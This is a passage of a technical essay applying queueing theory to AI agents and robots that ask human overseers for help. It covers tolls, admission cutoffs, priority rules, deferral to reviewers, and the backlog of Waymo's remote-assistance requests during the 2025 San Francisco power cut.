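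A company that sells its overseers' time and sets the toll to maximise its own revenue would charge 8 in the example, and robots would join only if they saw at most one request in the system. The total net benefit, including the company's revenue, would be 5.38, which is below the best possible 5.77 but well above the 4.57 that robots achieve when answers are free. Naor proved that the revenue-maximising toll is never lower than the toll that maximises total net benefit.

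*To Queue or Not to Queue* describes in detail a method Hassin found for reaching the best cutoff without a toll. Each new request goes straight to the overseer and interrupts whatever is in service, and waiting robots may leave at any time. The robot at the back of the line then delays nobody, since everyone who comes later is served first, so the best time for it to give up is also the best time for the group. The method would suit human overseers poorly, because the model ignores the harm done by constant interruptions. A robot could also return to the front by leaving and coming back as a new arrival.

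### When robots cannot see the line

Many agents cannot see the queue. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, studied customers who must decide whether to join without seeing it. A robot that cannot see the queue can only compare R with the average cost of joining. At a joining rate of λ, the average time in an M/M/1 system is W = 1/(μ − λ), which rises with λ, so robots keep joining until all have joined or the average cost reaches R.

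In the example, all the robots join. At λ = 0.9 the average time in the system is 10, and a delay that long exactly cancels the value of each robot's answer. The total net benefit is therefore zero, the same as it would be without an overseer.

To find the best joining rate, write the total cost of waiting per unit of time as CλW and ask how it changes when λ rises slightly. The result is

CW + Cλ(dW/dλ)

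The first term is the time the newcomer itself spends in the system, and the second, its congestion cost, is the time it adds for the other robots. In an M/M/1 system at 90% utilisation, these are 10 and 90 times the average time the overseer takes to answer. If an answer takes 4 minutes on average, one more request delays the other robots by six hours in total.

Setting the sum of the two terms equal to R gives the best joining rate, μ − √(Cμ/R), which is 0.68 in the example. At that rate, about three-quarters of the robots should ask for help and the rest should stay out. The choice is random because nothing distinguishes the robots. The net benefit is then 4.68. A joining fee of 6.84, equal to the congestion cost at that rate, would lead robots to join at the best rate.

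The value of seeing the line depends on how many requests there are:

| Requests per unit of time | Line hidden, self-interested | Line hidden, best joining rate | Line visible, self-interested | Line visible, best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.46 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.68 | 4.57 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 4.68 | 4.09 | 6.00 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 4.68 | 0.99 | 7.14 |

At a rate of 0.9, showing self-interested robots the length of the line raises their net benefit from zero to 4.57, nearly as much as perfect control of a hidden line. A toll adds another 1.2. But at a rate of 2, self-interested robots that can see the line gain less than one unit in total, because the line is almost always near its limit of ten. A designer who plans to expand a fleet should therefore not rely on a queue display alone.

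Adding one overseer can greatly reduce the delay each request causes for others. With three overseers and 40 requests an hour, one more request adds about 95 minutes to the combined waiting time of the others. With four overseers, it adds about 5 minutes. If the designer has hired enough overseers, it hardly matters whether robots take congestion into account.

When robots differ in value, the wrong ones may also fill a hidden line. Suppose one kind gains 10 from an answer and loses 1 per unit of time, as before, and another gains 90 and loses 10 per unit of time. If there are unlimited requests of both kinds, the first kind joins until the average time in the system is 10. The second kind would then lose 100 by waiting for an answer worth 90, so it stays out, and the total net benefit is zero. If only the second kind joined, at the rate that maximizes net benefit, the net benefit would be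 40. *To Queue or Not to Queue* reports that, in general, self-interest favours the kind with the highest ratio of R to C, which need not be the kind that benefits most from the overseer. A fleet has this problem if it mixes agents that do minor chores and lose little by waiting with expensive ones that lose a lot.

### The cost of going without an answer

Naor assumed that a customer who balks loses nothing. That is reasonable for a shopper who walks past a busy store, but a robot that balks must still try to solve its problem alone, and it may fail.

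Part of this is easy to repair. Suppose a finished task is worth v, a failure costs a further K, and a robot that acts alone fails with probability p. If an overseer's answer always leads to success, then asking is worth

R = p(v + K)

more than acting alone, and the cutoff formulas hold with this R. If v + K is 10, robots with failure chances of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 should have self-interested cutoffs of 9, 4 and 2. If a failure costs 1,000, even a robot with a failure chance of 0.2 should wait behind nearly 200 others. Balking is sensible only when failure is cheap or unlikely.

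The formulas no longer hold if a failed robot comes back to the overseer for repair. A robot that asks for help takes up the overseer's time for one answer, while a robot that balks takes up, on average, its chance of failure p times the length of a repair. Balking therefore saves the overseer time only if a repair takes less than 1.1 times as long as an answer when p is 0.9, or less than five times as long when p is 0.2. Robots that are likely to fail may add to the overseer's work by staying out of the line.

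Each robot's decision to join depends on its estimate of its chances of succeeding without help. Dai and Sycara addressed such self-assessment in a game-theoretic queueing model with decentralised decisions, and also analysed the trade-off between human interaction and performance. In Naor's terms, a more skilled operator raises the service rate μ, which makes every robot more willing to join, while a robot that overrates itself sets R, the value of being helped, too low.

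In a crowded system, underestimating R can increase the net benefit. If every robot in the example valued an answer at 5 instead of its true value of 10, the self-interested cutoff would be 5. The net benefit, measured at the true value, would be 5.67, compared with 4.57 when robots estimate accurately. But the error helps only because there is no toll, and relying on it would be unwise where failures are dangerous.

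Operators may also have interests of their own. In *A Mechanism Design Model in Multi-Robot Service Queues with Strategic Operators*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2012) considered operators whose abilities the designer does not know, and found that a two-level pay scheme can motivate them to take on a suitable workload.

### Boats that learn when to ask

Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, let simulated boats learn when to balk. They chose learning because Naor's model gives no indication of how to set R and C for a robot and leaves out the cost of failure. (Their summary of Naor's rule also leaves the newcomer's own request out of the expected delay. A designer who copies it would set the cutoff one too high.)

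In the simulation, five boats had to visit 30 places on a body of water under one simulated operator. A boat that carried on without help failed with probability 0.9 if its battery was low, 0.4 if it was about to cross a dangerous area, and 0.2 if it was at risk of losing its connection. These problems arose at a rate of λ = 0.25 and the operator resolved them at μ = 0.27, so an operator who received every request would have been busy about 93% of the time. Raeissi's thesis measures these times in seconds, which would mean the operator resolved a problem in less than four seconds on average, so the ratio of the two rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

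The boats learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every try. Raeissi and Farinelli compared three versions. In the first, each boat based its decisions only on its own condition and how many places it had left to visit. In the second, each boat also took into account how many boats were waiting. In the third, a single learner used the full state of all five boats to decide for each of them. Training took about 90 hours for each version and more than 4,000 simulated missions of 20 events each.

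In 30 test runs, boats given the length of the line earned 56% more reward than boats without it, and waited 40% less on average. They also did better than the single learner, which had to handle more than a million possible states. Because the boats were all alike, it mattered only how many were waiting, not which ones. Naor's robots also decide whether to join based on that number alone.

Raeissi and Farinelli then compared the learned rules with queues that every boat had to join. When the boats could see the line, the learned rule gave a total idle time up to 68% lower than first come, first served. This comparison favours the learned rule, because a mandatory queue at 93% utilisation is about the worst alternative.

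The reward figure is harder to interpret than the two time figures because a higher reward did not always mean a better outcome. A boat that balked and managed alone scored 0.3. Putting the simulation's rates into the published formula gives a boat that balked and failed a score of about −2.2 plus the number of boats waiting. With three boats waiting, a boat that failed therefore scored about 0.8, more than one that succeeded. The added term may be meant to credit boats for staying out of a long line.

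An earlier set of simulations in Raeissi's thesis shows what the boats gave up to wait less. The simulations include a cutoff based on Naor's, with a higher R for more dangerous events and a C that depends on how many places the boat still has to visit. Each figure is an average over 20 runs of 30 requests each.

| Rule | Total waiting time | Requests balked | Requests ending in failure |
|---|---|---|---|
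| First come, first served, no balking | 356 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest job first, no balking | 256 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| Naor-style cutoff | 139 seconds | 34% | 14% |
| One boat learns, the others use the cutoff | 163 seconds | 28% | 9% |
| All boats use the rule that one boat learned | 209 seconds | 10% | 1% |

The Naor-style cutoff saved 70 seconds of waiting compared with the learned rule in the last row, but caused about four more failures. It is the better rule only if preventing a failure is worth less than about 18 seconds of waiting, roughly the time five average answers take.

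The failures in these simulations were mild. Raeissi and Farinelli write that balking is acceptable in their setting because a failure adds only a limited amount of time. A boat that sinks, or an agent that deletes a customer's records, does far more harm. But according to the thesis, the comparison was unfair to balking in one respect, since boats that waited for the operator never failed, however long they waited. A real boat with a low battery could run out of power in the queue.

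### Robots with one owner

One could object that Naor's problem does not arise in a fleet with a single owner, because the robots, unlike shoppers who compete with each other, have no interests of their own.

Naor's model covers this case. It requires a measurable common good, and Naor's first example is a single decision maker who controls both the customers and the server. The gap appears whenever each robot considers only its own task. A delivery robot told to finish its route as fast as possible compares R with its own expected delay, and so joins a line of nine. Although the robot is following its instructions, the owner loses the same 1.2 units as a crowd of selfish customers would.

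*Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) has a numerical example with no selfish participants. A customer-support platform decides whether each user joins a queue for a human or goes straight to an AI system. One rule considers users one at a time and picks the human queue whenever that is better for the user, given the current wait. The best policy sends fewer users to the queue, especially when it is still short, to leave room for later users who would gain more from a human.

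The objection is right about the remedy, which is much easier with one owner. The owner can write the toll into every robot's objective, without having to collect money or persuade customers to accept a cap. The owner does have to know the arrival rate, which a self-interested robot can ignore, and has to revise the toll as the fleet grows. But the toll doesn't have to be exact. If requests in the example rose from 0.9 to 2 per unit of time and the toll stayed at 5.5, the net benefit would be 6.5, compared with 7.1 for the best toll and 1.0 without one.

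Robots that learn by trial and error are less certain to settle on the self-interested cutoff. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) notes that Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge when several agents learn at once. The paper simulates 100 such learners in Braess's paradox, a traffic problem in which a new road makes every journey slower if all drivers choose the best route for themselves. The learners ended up far better off than the theory of self-interested drivers predicts. Language-model agents fit the queueing model even less well, since their training may give them values of R and C that nobody chose.

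The boat experiments cannot show how large the gap is in practice. Each reward went to the boat that made the decision, and all three versions used the same reward formula, so the comparison measured only what the boats gained by seeing more. Measuring what they would gain by taking each other's delays into account would require training the same boats twice, once on their own waiting time and once on the whole team's.

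The owner of a working fleet can look for a rougher sign, which is whether adding robots reduces the total work the fleet completes. If it does, the robots are probably joining lines they should stay out of, unless the extra load has made the overseers slower or less accurate. In the single-overseer example, when requests rise from 0.8 to 1.0 per unit of time, the total net benefit falls from 4.85 to 4.09 if robots consider only themselves, but rises from 5.46 to 6.00 under the best cutoff.

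## Deciding centrally which requests to admit and which to answer first

A toll changes what a robot gains by joining the line, but the robot still decides whether to join. If all requests pass through one program, that program can decide instead, and it can compare requests with one another, which no single robot can do. It has to decide which requests to admit and when an overseer should answer each one.

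### A bar that rises with the line

Miller (1969), in *A Queueing Reward System with Several Customer Classes*, considered a pool of servers whose customers bring different rewards. A controller accepts or rejects each customer to maximize long-run reward. Accepting a customer who takes the last free server may mean turning away a more valuable one a moment later, so the controller should require a higher reward as the pool gets busier. According to *Operating Imperfect AI*, Stidham (1985) extended rules of this kind to networks of queues.

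For an agent, the reward for an answer is the loss that the answer prevents. The controller should therefore send a request to an overseer when

expected cost of acting alone ≥ review fee + Δ(q)

where Δ(q) is the extra long-run cost of having q + 1 requests in the system instead of q. It covers the new request's own time in the system as well as its congestion cost. It rises with q because an extra request keeps the line longer until the pool next catches up, and a pool with a long line takes longer to catch up.

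Suppose the agents of the running example have 40 questions an hour between them, and that acting without an answer costs anything from 0 to 40 minutes of an agent's work, with every value equally likely. There is no review fee, and an agent that asks stops work until it has its answer. For the pool of three, the rule with the lowest long-run cost has these cutoffs:

| Requests already in the system | Smallest expected loss that justifies asking |
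|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 minutes |
| 2 | 7.6 minutes |
| 3 | 10.6 minutes |
| 5 | 15.9 minutes |
| 8 | 22.5 minutes |

A request that arrives when the system is empty takes 4 minutes to answer and adds 1.6 minutes of delay for other agents. An agent that finds eight requests ahead of it loses an expected 12 minutes itself and adds 10.5 minutes of delay for the others.

If every question went to the pool, the fleet would lose the work of about nine agents at any time. The best fixed cutoff, about 11 minutes, reduces that loss to 3.7 agents, and the rising bar reduces it to 3.5. While the load is steady, setting the bar at a sensible level matters far more than making it rise. The rising bar is more useful when the load changes. If the agents' questions doubled to 80 an hour, the fixed cutoff would send 58 an hour to a pool that can answer 45, and the line would grow without limit. The rising bar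 would admit fewer and fewer requests until the line stopped growing.

Some companies already adjust their escalation thresholds. Wang and colleagues mention OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, whose customer-service agents follow thresholds that can change when staffing is tight.

### When the model becomes less reliable

The right cutoff also depends on how reliable the AI system currently is. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, each task has a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system switches at random between more and less reliable states. In a less reliable state, the same score means a higher expected loss. The best rule is to send a task to a person if its score is at least T(q, θ), where q is the number of tasks already with the reviewers and θ is the current reliability state. A controller can compute these cutoffs in advance and look one up whenever a task arrives.

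A fall in reliability makes acting alone more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the cutoff. But it also means that more tasks will need a person while the bad state lasts, so each place in the line becomes more valuable, which is a reason to raise the cutoff. The paper proves that the cutoff falls if the first effect is at least as large as the second for every risk score and every line length.

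That condition is very strict, and a designer can't check it without solving the whole model. In the paper's simulation, the penalty for acting alone is 50 times the square of the risk score in the good state and 100 times the square in the bad one. A task with a score of zero has no penalty in either state, so the condition holds only if Δ(q) doesn't rise when reliability falls. The simulation's plotted cutoffs are lower in the bad state, as one would hope, but a designer should compute the cutoffs for their own system before assuming the same.

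### The capacity limit

A lower cutoff sends more tasks to people, whose capacity is limited. If an organisation limits the expected loss it will accept from tasks that nobody reviews, that limit determines the highest cutoff allowed in each state, and therefore the minimum rate at which tasks must go to people. *Operating Imperfect AI* proves that if this rate, averaged over time, is below the pool's total service rate, some rule respects the limit and keeps the average line finite. If it is above the service rate, no rule can do both. Either the line grows indefinitely or the system acts alone on tasks that it should have sent to a person.

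For example, the pool of three can answer 45 requests an hour. Suppose people must review 36 tasks an hour when the model works normally and 72 when it is unreliable. If the model is unreliable 20% of the time, the average is 43.2 an hour, which the pool can handle. If it is unreliable 30% of the time, the average is 46.8, and no choice of cutoffs will let the pool keep up.

Waits can still be long when the average is below the limit. The backlog grows by 27 tasks an hour during an unreliable spell, so a two-hour spell leaves about 54 tasks waiting. Afterwards the pool has only 9 answers an hour to spare, so it needs another six hours to clear the backlog.

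The paper's simulation is less convincing than its theorems. It models a content-moderation system with ten tasks a minute and five reviewers, and compares a fixed cutoff with two rules that respond to the line:

| Rule | Average total cost | Average number with reviewers | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed cutoff | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the line only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
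| Responds to the line and to reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The last rule's cost is 55% lower than the fixed cutoff's, but two errors in the paper are reasons for caution. The paper states that five reviewers complete 7.5 tasks a minute, but at 1.2 tasks a minute each, they complete 6. It also attributes "massive queues" during bursts of arrivals to the fixed rule, whereas its table gives that rule an average queue of 0.22 tasks, the shortest of the three.

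The line was so short that the fixed rule can have sent only about one task in forty to a reviewer. At the stated costs, reviewing nothing would cost about 64 a minute, so a cost of 58 means that the rule hardly used its reviewers. The Erlang C formula gives a cost of about 22 a minute for a fixed rule that always sends the riskier half of tasks to reviewers, with a capacity of 6 tasks a minute. That is lower than the cost of any of the three rules in the table, if the table's costs are also per minute, as the figure for the fixed rule suggests. The 55% therefore doesn't show how much a rising bar helps.

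### When a person must review every risky action

A system that raises its threshold for requesting help when overseers are busy will act alone on tasks it would have sent to a person an hour earlier. This is reasonable if mistakes cost money and someone has estimated how much. It is not acceptable if company policy or the law requires a person to approve the action, or if the action could do irreversible harm, because the action is just as dangerous when overseers are busy. In principle the formula already sends such actions to a person, since a large enough expected loss outweighs any congestion, but the expected loss is an estimate, and estimates are least reliable for rare disasters.

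A designer can instead fix the bar for actions that require review and raise it only for other actions. If a quarter of the 40 requests an hour are mandatory, they take up 22% of the pool's time, and the controller can turn away as many of the other 30 as necessary. If mandatory requests alone exceed 45 an hour, the organisation needs more overseers or fewer risky actions.

An agent that gets no answer can also leave the action undone, as the purchasing system in *SARC* does. The controller then compares the downsides of asking with those of not acting. Some decisions don't allow inaction, though. A social network must either show or hide a post while it waits for a reviewer, and either choice may be wrong.

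### Finding out which cases need a person

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this decision. It cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer. In its model, the AI system first decides whether to show or hide a new post, then whether to queue it for a human reviewer, who may reverse the first decision.

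Computing Δ(q) requires the arrival rate, which changes all day. Lykouris and Weng's rule does without it. A post joins the line if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the expected harm per period if the AI system makes the better of its two choices, ℓ is the number of periods for which people will view the post, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets how much harm justifies one more post in the line. The length of the line thus takes the place of the congestion cost, and the rule needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing.

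The rule also differs from the common practice of reviewing posts whose estimated harm is close to zero. A type of post may look clearly acceptable on average and still include a few very harmful ones. Reviewing that type can prevent more harm than reviewing a borderline type whose posts are all nearly harmless.

Lykouris and Weng use an example to show why simpler rules fail. One new post arrives each period, and reviewers finish one post every two periods on average. If the system never sends posts for review, the reviewers sit idle when they could have checked half of the posts. Sending every post makes the line keep growing, and before long every review comes after the post's audience has gone. In both cases the avoidable loss grows in proportion to ℓ, while under the proposed rule it grows only with the square root of ℓ.

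They also simulated 500,000 periods, alternating between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. The rule's avoidable loss stayed close to zero, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse. One of the five knew the arrival rates and the staffing schedule, and admitted as many posts as the reviewers could handle on average. That leaves reviewers no spare time to clear a backlog, so they fall behind, as any pool does at 100% utilisation.

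All this assumes that r is known. In practice the system has to estimate r from the reviewers' decisions, which it gets only for posts it sent to them. Lykouris and Weng construct a case with text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. The text posts arrive first and form a long line. Reviewers always work on the longer line, and videos have a much shorter life, so their line stays shorter and no reviewer ever sees one. The system therefore gets no evidence that videos are dangerous and shows them all. The remedy is to let one post at a time skip the line if its label would help estimate r.

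*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for language models that answer questions. For each question, the model writes 20 answers, and its confidence is the share that agree with the one it chooses. The controller must estimate how often the model is right at each level of confidence, but it can check an answer only by sending the question to an expert. The algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far. At first this sends more questions to the experts, though fewer when the line is long.

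On medical exam questions, agreement among a model's 20 answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. When all 20 agreed, the larger of two models was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning rule. The same rule was competitive on two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative. An admission rule for agents therefore needs some overseer time for checking its risk estimates, including on cases that look safe.

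The costs in such a model also need to be set carefully. Saketos and colleagues set the cost of a wrong answer at 1 and the cost of a review at 0.25, plus a small charge for waiting. With these values, it is never worth reviewing an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when the line is empty. That threshold may be fine for exam questions but would be reckless for prescriptions.

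### Which request to answer first

Whenever an overseer becomes free, the controller has to choose a request from the line. Under the classical cμ rule, it picks the request with the highest product of c and μ. Here c is the cost of each minute that a request waits, not the number of overseers, and μ is the service rate for requests of that kind.

Two waiting requests, A and B, are enough to show the reasoning. If the overseer answers A first, B waits 1/μ_A longer, at a cost of c_B/μ_A. If the overseer answers B first, A waits 1/μ_B longer, at a cost of c_A/μ_B. A should therefore go first if c_B/μ_A < c_A/μ_B, or equivalently if c_A μ_A > c_B μ_B. For example, a ten-minute investigation should go ahead of a two-minute approval only if delaying the investigation costs more than five times as much per minute as delaying the approval.

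In the running example, suppose a quarter of the 40 requests an hour are urgent, and both kinds take 4 minutes to answer on average. Overseers finish the answer they are working on, then take an urgent request if one is waiting. The probability that a request has to wait is still 0.80, so an urgent request waits 0.80/(45 − 10) of an hour on average, or 1.4 minutes. Ordinary requests wait 1/(1 − ρ) = 9 times as long, or 12.3 minutes.

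The average over all requests is still 9.6 minutes, because the waiting time saved by urgent requests is added to ordinary ones. This trade can be worthwhile, since urgent requests wait almost as little as they would with a fourth overseer, while ordinary requests wait less than three minutes longer than before. *M/G/c Queueing Systems with Multiple Customer Classes* (Federgruen and Groenevelt, 1988) describes which combinations of average waits a manager can reach by changing priorities.

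Priority also protects urgent requests from an overload. If the total rises to 44 an hour, with a quarter still urgent, urgent requests wait 1.7 minutes and ordinary ones wait 76 minutes. If one of the three overseers leaves, urgent requests still wait only 3 minutes, while the line of ordinary requests grows without limit. A designer who watches only the urgent line could easily miss that growth. The protection depends on requests being labeled honestly, a condition that *Price and service discrimination in queuing systems* (2000) studies for paying customers.

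When some requests take much longer than others, giving some priority can also reduce the average wait across all requests. For example, the single overseer from the staffing calculations receives a third of the requests, nine in ten of which take 2 minutes and the rest 22. If the overseer answers in order of arrival, every request waits 52 minutes on average. If the short ones go first, they wait 10 minutes on average and the long ones 87, and the overall average falls to 17 minutes. But the controller has to recognise a long request before anyone opens it, and someone should make sure that the long ones aren't the most serious.

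### Showing operators one request or the whole line

The calculations so far assume that overseers take whichever request the software picks. Overseers who can see the whole queue may choose differently. They may have information that the software lacks, but choosing also takes attention.

Chien and colleagues compared three displays for operators supervising robots that searched for disaster victims. One showed all the robots that needed help, another showed only the robot that had waited longest, and the third put the quickest job first. In an earlier experiment, operators who saw only the longest-waiting robot performed worse than those who saw the whole queue.

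In the new comparison, each of the first two displays did worst on at least one measure. Operators who saw only the longest-waiting robot missed the fewest victims, perhaps because they spent less time choosing. The quickest-first display ranked between the other two on missed victims and was statistically indistinguishable from the best on every other measure. That doesn't prove it was as good as the best, but it suggests that software can choose the order without making operators noticeably worse at the job.

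People who use AI agents have started to build such tools themselves. Wang and colleagues cite an internal study at the AI company Anthropic that describes employees who built tools to sort competing requests from their agents.

### A score for each robot

The cμ rule covers requests that are already waiting. An overseer can also help a robot that hasn't asked, for instance by steering it through a difficult crossing before it gets stuck. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) models delivery robots that pass through a series of points in a city. At each point a robot may move on, or get stuck until an operator frees it. An operator can take control of any robot, stuck or not, which changes its chances of moving on.

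A computer could in theory find the best assignment of operators for every combination of robot states, but a team of forty robots can have far too many combinations to work through. With ten points on each route, a robot has 21 possible states, because it can be working or stuck at each point or have finished. Forty such robots have more than 10^52 combinations.

Dahiya and colleagues instead treat the fleet as a restless bandit problem, in which several processes keep changing whether or not anyone attends to them. They give each robot a score called a Whittle index. If every period of an operator's attention carried a fixed penalty, a robot's index would be the penalty at which helping it in its current state was exactly as good as leaving it alone. At each step, the operators help the robots with the highest indices. A computer can calculate each robot's index separately, so 40 robots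 need only 40 small calculations, however many operators there are.

For a robot that stays stuck until someone frees it and needs nothing afterwards, the Whittle index is proportional to cμ, so it extends the older cμ rule. The index is well defined only if raising the penalty for helping never makes help worthwhile in a state where it wasn't before. Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions for this that a designer can check for each state of each robot. In their simulations, the index rule came close to the best possible result and outperformed several simpler rules, including one that reacts to faults and others that look one or two steps ahead.

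### Why one score per task can fail

The cμ rule and the Whittle index both score each task independently of the others. Wang and colleagues prove that when agents can also search for the answer themselves, no such score always ranks the right task first. In their small example, the person is always available and answers one question per period, and an agent whose question isn't being answered can search its records once.

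| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.135 for starting with B. When C joins them, the person should answer B first, for a cost of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for starting with A. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score based on each request alone that ranks A above B in the first case will also rank A above B in the second, where B should go first.

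C can only get its answer from the person, so it has to wait while the person handles any other task that still needs an answer. If the person starts with A, C waits an extra period with probability 0.9, because B's search will probably fail. If the person starts with B, that probability falls to 0.25, because A's search will probably succeed. With A and B alone, starting with A is better by 0.035, but C's shorter wait is worth 0.325, so starting with B is better when all three are counted.

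Considering all tasks together soon becomes impractical, so Wang and colleagues consider them in pairs. They first compute the cost of each task as if it had a person to itself, then how much the total cost of each pair rises when the two tasks share one person. If both tasks can only wait for the person, this extra cost is the smaller of their two delay costs times the average wait for the person to become available. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available in half of all periods, the extra cost is 2. To estimate the future cost of a whole group, the controller adds up the individual costs and the extra costs of all pairs. In each period it chooses the searches, questions and answers that give the lowest expected total.

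On 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this method's cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was 18% lower than when agents always ask and the most urgent question goes first, 29% lower than when they search once and then ask, and 31% lower than when they ask in random order.

Most of that saving is possible without coordination. A policy that weighs searching against asking for each task separately, ignoring the delay to other tasks, came within 1.24% of the best on average, although in one case it was 21% worse. Coordination matters more when many tasks share one person. With 48 tasks, pairwise coordination did 12% better than that policy, and each decision took only 44 milliseconds on a personal computer.

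Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on groups of four tasks in which language-model agents chose suppliers. When the person was available in a quarter of periods and searching was expensive, pairwise coordination cost 11% less on average than treating each task separately. The saving varied widely between the ten groups tested, but the average was close to the 9% the model had predicted. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, the two policies cost exactly the same.

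The method requires an estimate of how often the person is available. When this estimate was 20 percentage points too low, the controller's average cost was 0.74% above the best possible, compared with 0.53% for the policy that treats tasks separately.

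## When many agents ask at once

The staffing formulas and most of the admission rules above assume that requests arrive independently. That assumption fails when many agents run into the same problem. This happened on a large scale in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut led Waymo's robotaxis to ask for help faster than remote staff could answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

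A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

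Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 PM Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

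Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop the car could not end without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo pointed out that dark signals did not cause all of the stops, since some cars were stuck in traffic. The company had at first refused to give regulators the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) later reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco noted.

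The delays also affected others in the city. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended service, perhaps partly because cars returning to the depot still had to cross intersections with dark signals. The power cut also overloaded a second queue, Waymo's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold.

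The pool fell surprisingly far behind for its size. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 20-second check, the work would have totaled 39 hours, which the 70 assistants that Waymo reported two months later could finish in 33 minutes. So the checks may have taken much longer than 20 seconds, cars may have requested repeat checks, or most of the assistants may have been unavailable. Waymo has not published the figures needed to determine the cause.

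Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might have added to the delays caused by the staff shortage. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request doesn't help until the car in front has moved, so the order of answers matters more than it does in an ordinary queue.

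### Forty requests in the same minute

Suppose the line is empty when all 40 agents in the running example ask at once, perhaps because a service they all use has failed. Three overseers start on the first three requests and then finish one every 80 seconds on average. The last request waits 49 minutes, and the average wait is 23 minutes. With four overseers, who finish one request a minute, the average wait falls to 17 minutes.

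The fourth overseer cuts the average wait by nearly nine-tenths in ordinary hours, from 9.6 minutes to 1.1, but by only 29% in this surge. The ordinary wait depends mainly on the pool's spare capacity, which the fourth overseer quadruples, from 5 answers an hour to 20. The wait in a surge depends on total capacity, which rises by a third, from 45 answers an hour to 60. It would take 20 overseers to bring the average wait in this surge down to about a minute.

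The fourth overseer makes more difference to the requests that come later. If agents carry on with other work and keep sending 40 new requests an hour, three overseers need more than seven hours to clear the backlog, while four need less than two.

Larger pools of overseers are no better protected when all their agents ask at once. By the square-root rule, 31 overseers give 400 agents the same service level as four overseers give 40. But if every agent asks at once, the average wait is 22 minutes in the larger fleet and 17 in the smaller one, because the larger fleet has 13 agents per overseer instead of ten.

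### Groups of requests and busy spells

Many common causes affect only some of the agents, or take effect gradually. Queueing theory has two standard models for this. In one, requests come in batches, and the batches arrive as a Poisson process. In the other, the arrival rate switches at random between a calm level and a busy one. The table applies both models to the running example. Every row averages 40 requests an hour, and the busy spells in the final row last an hour on average.

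| Pattern of requests | Index of dispersion | Average wait, three overseers | Average wait, four overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 | 9.6 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Batches of five, eight times an hour | 5 | 33 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Batches of ten, four times an hour | 10 | 62 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 36 an hour for 90% of the time, 76 an hour for the rest | 7.5 | 43 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

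With three overseers, utilisation is 89% in every row, so a manager who tracks only utilisation will not notice the difference.

Kingman's approximation, which the British mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, is the usual way to estimate such waits without solving a full model. For one overseer it is

W_q ≈ (1/μ) × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (A + V)/2

V measures how uneven the answer times are, as in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. A measures how uneven the gaps between requests are, and equals their variance divided by the square of their mean. For Poisson arrivals, A is 1. For several overseers, a common version multiplies the Erlang C wait by (A + V)/2.

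Kingman assumed that each gap between requests is independent of the one before, but in a busy spell one short gap follows another. The gaps in the last row of the table have an A of only about 1.1, so Kingman's formula would give three overseers an average wait of 10 minutes. The true average is 43 minutes because the short gaps cluster.

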